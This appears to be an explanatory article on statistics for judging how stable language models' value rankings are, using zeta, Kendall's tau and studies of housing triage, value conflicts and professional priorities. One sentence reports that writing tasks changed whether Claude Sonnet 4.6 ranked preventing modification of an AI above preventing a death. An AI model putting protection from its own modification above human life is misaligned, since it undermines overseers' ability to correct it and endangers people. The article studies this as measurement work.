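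In their simulation with 30 items, using more of the pairs hardly changed the average estimate of zeta but raised tau from about 0.55 with 20% of the pairs to 1 with all of them. A tau of 1 suggests both rankings used the same simulated answers and differed only in which pairs they included. Rankings from two separate sets of noisy answers wouldn't agree perfectly, so this simulation overstates how stable the ranking is when every pair is compared.

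The tests with language models used records from homeless services in St. Louis and an emergency department in Boston. For each pair of households, the models chose which one was more likely to need homeless services again within two years. Each model compared a random 40% of the pairs in each list, and then a new random 40% in a second run. The researchers ranked each list twice, once from each run.

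| List | Zeta, Llama-3-8B | Zeta, DeepSeek | Zeta, Qwen2.5-7B | Tau, Llama-3-8B | Tau, DeepSeek | Tau, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **561 young people** | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| **698 families** | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| **500 emergency patients** | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

On the fourth list, which had 325 single adults, Llama again had the highest zeta (0.929) and Qwen the highest tau. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that a researcher would choose Llama if they looked only at loops, but Qwen if they looked only at agreement between runs.

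Llama's lead on zeta is solid, since it is at least five times larger than any difference between two runs of the same model. Qwen's lead on tau is much weaker, because there is only one tau per model and list, and on two of the lists Qwen is ahead of the runner-up by less than 0.002. For the emergency patients, the number of pairs that changed order between runs differs by about 150 of 124,750 across all three models. Qwen's lead is clearest on the list of families, where Llama's tau of 0.880 means that about 14,600 of the 243,253 pairs changed order. Such changes could matter a great deal to a family near the cutoff for housing.

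A model could have a high zeta but a lower tau if it sorts the items into a few groups. Suppose a model divides a long list into four equal groups, always prefers items from a higher group, and chooses at random within each group. Only triads within one group can be circular, so zeta is about 0.94. But a quarter of all pairs are within a group, and their order changes randomly from run to run, so tau between two runs is about 0.75. Llama may do something like this to a lesser degree, although the study didn't test it.

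Pokharel and colleagues recommend computing zeta on a small sample of items first. If zeta is high but tau is low, the remedy is to compare more pairs. Tau comes out too low in a small sample because each item is compared with fewer others. With 40% of the pairs, an item on a list of 30 is compared with about 12 others, while one on the list of families is compared with about 279. In almost every case, tau for the full list was well above the values from subsamples of 30 items.

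They also advise that more data won't help if zeta is low. That is true of more pairs, but more answers per pair may help. They collected one answer per pair in each run, and taking the majority of several answers reduces loops caused by random variation or the order of the options.

### What tau leaves out

Tau gives every reversed pair the same weight. In the four-item example, swapping A and B gives a tau of 0.67, and so does swapping C and D. If only the first item gets funding, only swapping A and B changes which item is funded. A study with a cutoff should also report how many items the two rankings share above it.

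Tau also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between strengths. Strengths of 8:4:2:1 and 1,000:4:2:1 have a tau of 1. If the gaps matter, the researcher can plot one set of log-strengths against the other.

When a model's preference between two items is nearly tied, noise may reverse their order, which lowers tau as much as reversing a strong preference would. One remedy is to treat pairs whose order is statistically unclear as ties and use tau-b. Listing the reversed pairs with their win rates in both rankings also helps, since a change from 51% to 49% is much smaller than one from 90% to 10%.

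A high correlation can also hide a change in the order of the one pair that a study is about. The writing tasks that Trhlik and colleagues used hardly changed the overall ranking of outcomes, but they changed whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of an AI above preventing a death.

### Multiple choice, free answers and persuasion

When researchers compare rankings from two question formats, seeing which values rise or fall is often more informative than a single coefficient. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) presents ConflictScope, a program that takes a researcher's list of values, of any length, and writes scenarios in which two of them conflict. A language model plays the user, and the program ranks the tested model's values from that model's free-text answers. In free text, models gave less support to protective values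 such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as user autonomy, than they did in multiple-choice answers.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found a partly similar shift in ten models. It compared how the models ranked ten values in an abstract questionnaire, which asked about one value at a time, with how they ranked them in concrete conflicts. Broad, abstract values tended to rank lower in the conflicts, while personal agency, established practices and the welfare of people close by tended to rank higher. Noise alone would be unlikely to move so many models in the same direction, but these comparisons change several things at once. For instance, switching from multiple choice to free answers changes both how the model responds and how the researchers decide which value won.

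A model's ranking can also change because somebody tries to change it. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tried six kinds of prompt, including direct instructions, personas, persuasion and scenarios, on eight models from three families. The rankings of large models moved much more than those of small ones, and scenarios had the strongest effect. The instability in the paper's subtitle, "LLM Value Rankings are Not Stable", is therefore different from disagreement between runs. A model that moves a value up when told to may just be following instructions, which larger models generally do better. Liu and colleagues treat the same flexibility as useful, since a detailed order of values in the system prompt improved agreement with that order by 14%.

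Tang and colleagues also found that some values, such as privacy and respect, are correlated. If such values move up or down a ranking together, a single change can reverse many pairs, and the resulting drop in tau may be mistaken for the effect of many separate changes.

For very short lists, reporting the orders themselves is better than reporting tau. *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* tested how ten models rank users, institutional authorities and professional standards when their demands conflict. Across 7,136 scenarios, the order of users and authorities differed between medicine and law. With three items and no ties, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so it adds almost nothing to this finding.

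### Ten values in eight models

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models choose between ten values in seven professional fields, at temperature 0. Each model answered 14,175 questions covering the 45 pairs of values. Each prompt named two values and some circumstances, such as the field and the deadline. The model wrote a dilemma to match, then chose a side. It did this five times for each set of circumstances.

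When Lee repeated some prompts three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6% of the time. They made the same choice in all five dilemmas for the same circumstances only 57.4 to 69.2% of the time. Lee concludes that the framing of a dilemma affects the models' choices much more than random variation does.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because five answers are less likely to all agree than two. If five answers aren't unanimous, they split 4–1 or 3–2, so 60% or 40% of the pairs among them agree. Two dilemmas for the same circumstances must therefore have led to the same choice between 74 and 88% of the time, depending on the model and on how the answers split. This is still below the agreement for repeated prompts, so Lee's conclusion holds, but the gap is smaller than it looks.

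With only two options, at least three of five answers must agree, so this agreement is not evidence of genuine preferences, though Lee also treats it as such.

Lee doesn't report tau, but the published win rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 are enough to compute it.

| Rankings compared | Discordant pairs out of 45 | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All fields and defence** | 3 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| **All fields and healthcare** | 7 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
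| **Defence and healthcare** | 10 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The first two rows overstate the agreement a little, because the ranking for all fields includes the answers about defence and healthcare. All three values of tau are significantly different from zero, even though the two rankings in the last comparison put ten pairs in opposite orders.

The same test can also make related rankings look unrelated. On defence questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast order 30 of the 45 pairs of values the same way, and both put security, universalism and benevolence in the top four. Yet their tau of 0.33 isn't significant for ten items. Claude ranks power last, while Grok ranks it fifth. Each model wrote its own dilemmas, so some of these differences may come from the questions rather than the models' priorities.

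Comparing values within one model is also different from comparing models on one value. *Stick to your Role!* (2024), an early study of 21 models, uses two terms from psychology for this distinction. *Ipsative* stability means that one model's values keep their order across contexts, and *rank-order* stability means that the models keep their order on a given value. If defence questions raised the priority of security by the same amount in every model, the models would keep their order on security, but security could move up in each model's own ranking.

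Lee's main finding is that four models put universalism first and four put security first. Two models that differed only in which of these values came first and which came second would have one discordant pair out of 45 and a tau of 0.96, so the difference would barely show in a table of taus.

We need the win rates to judge which of Claude's seven reversals in healthcare are real. Each value appears in 405 healthcare questions, so if the answers were independent, a win rate would have a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points. Self-direction overtook security by only 4.4 points (72.8% against 68.4%), which could be noise. Hedonism trailed conformity by 15.6 points across all fields but led it by 15.6 points in healthcare, and noise of this size can't explain such a large reversal.
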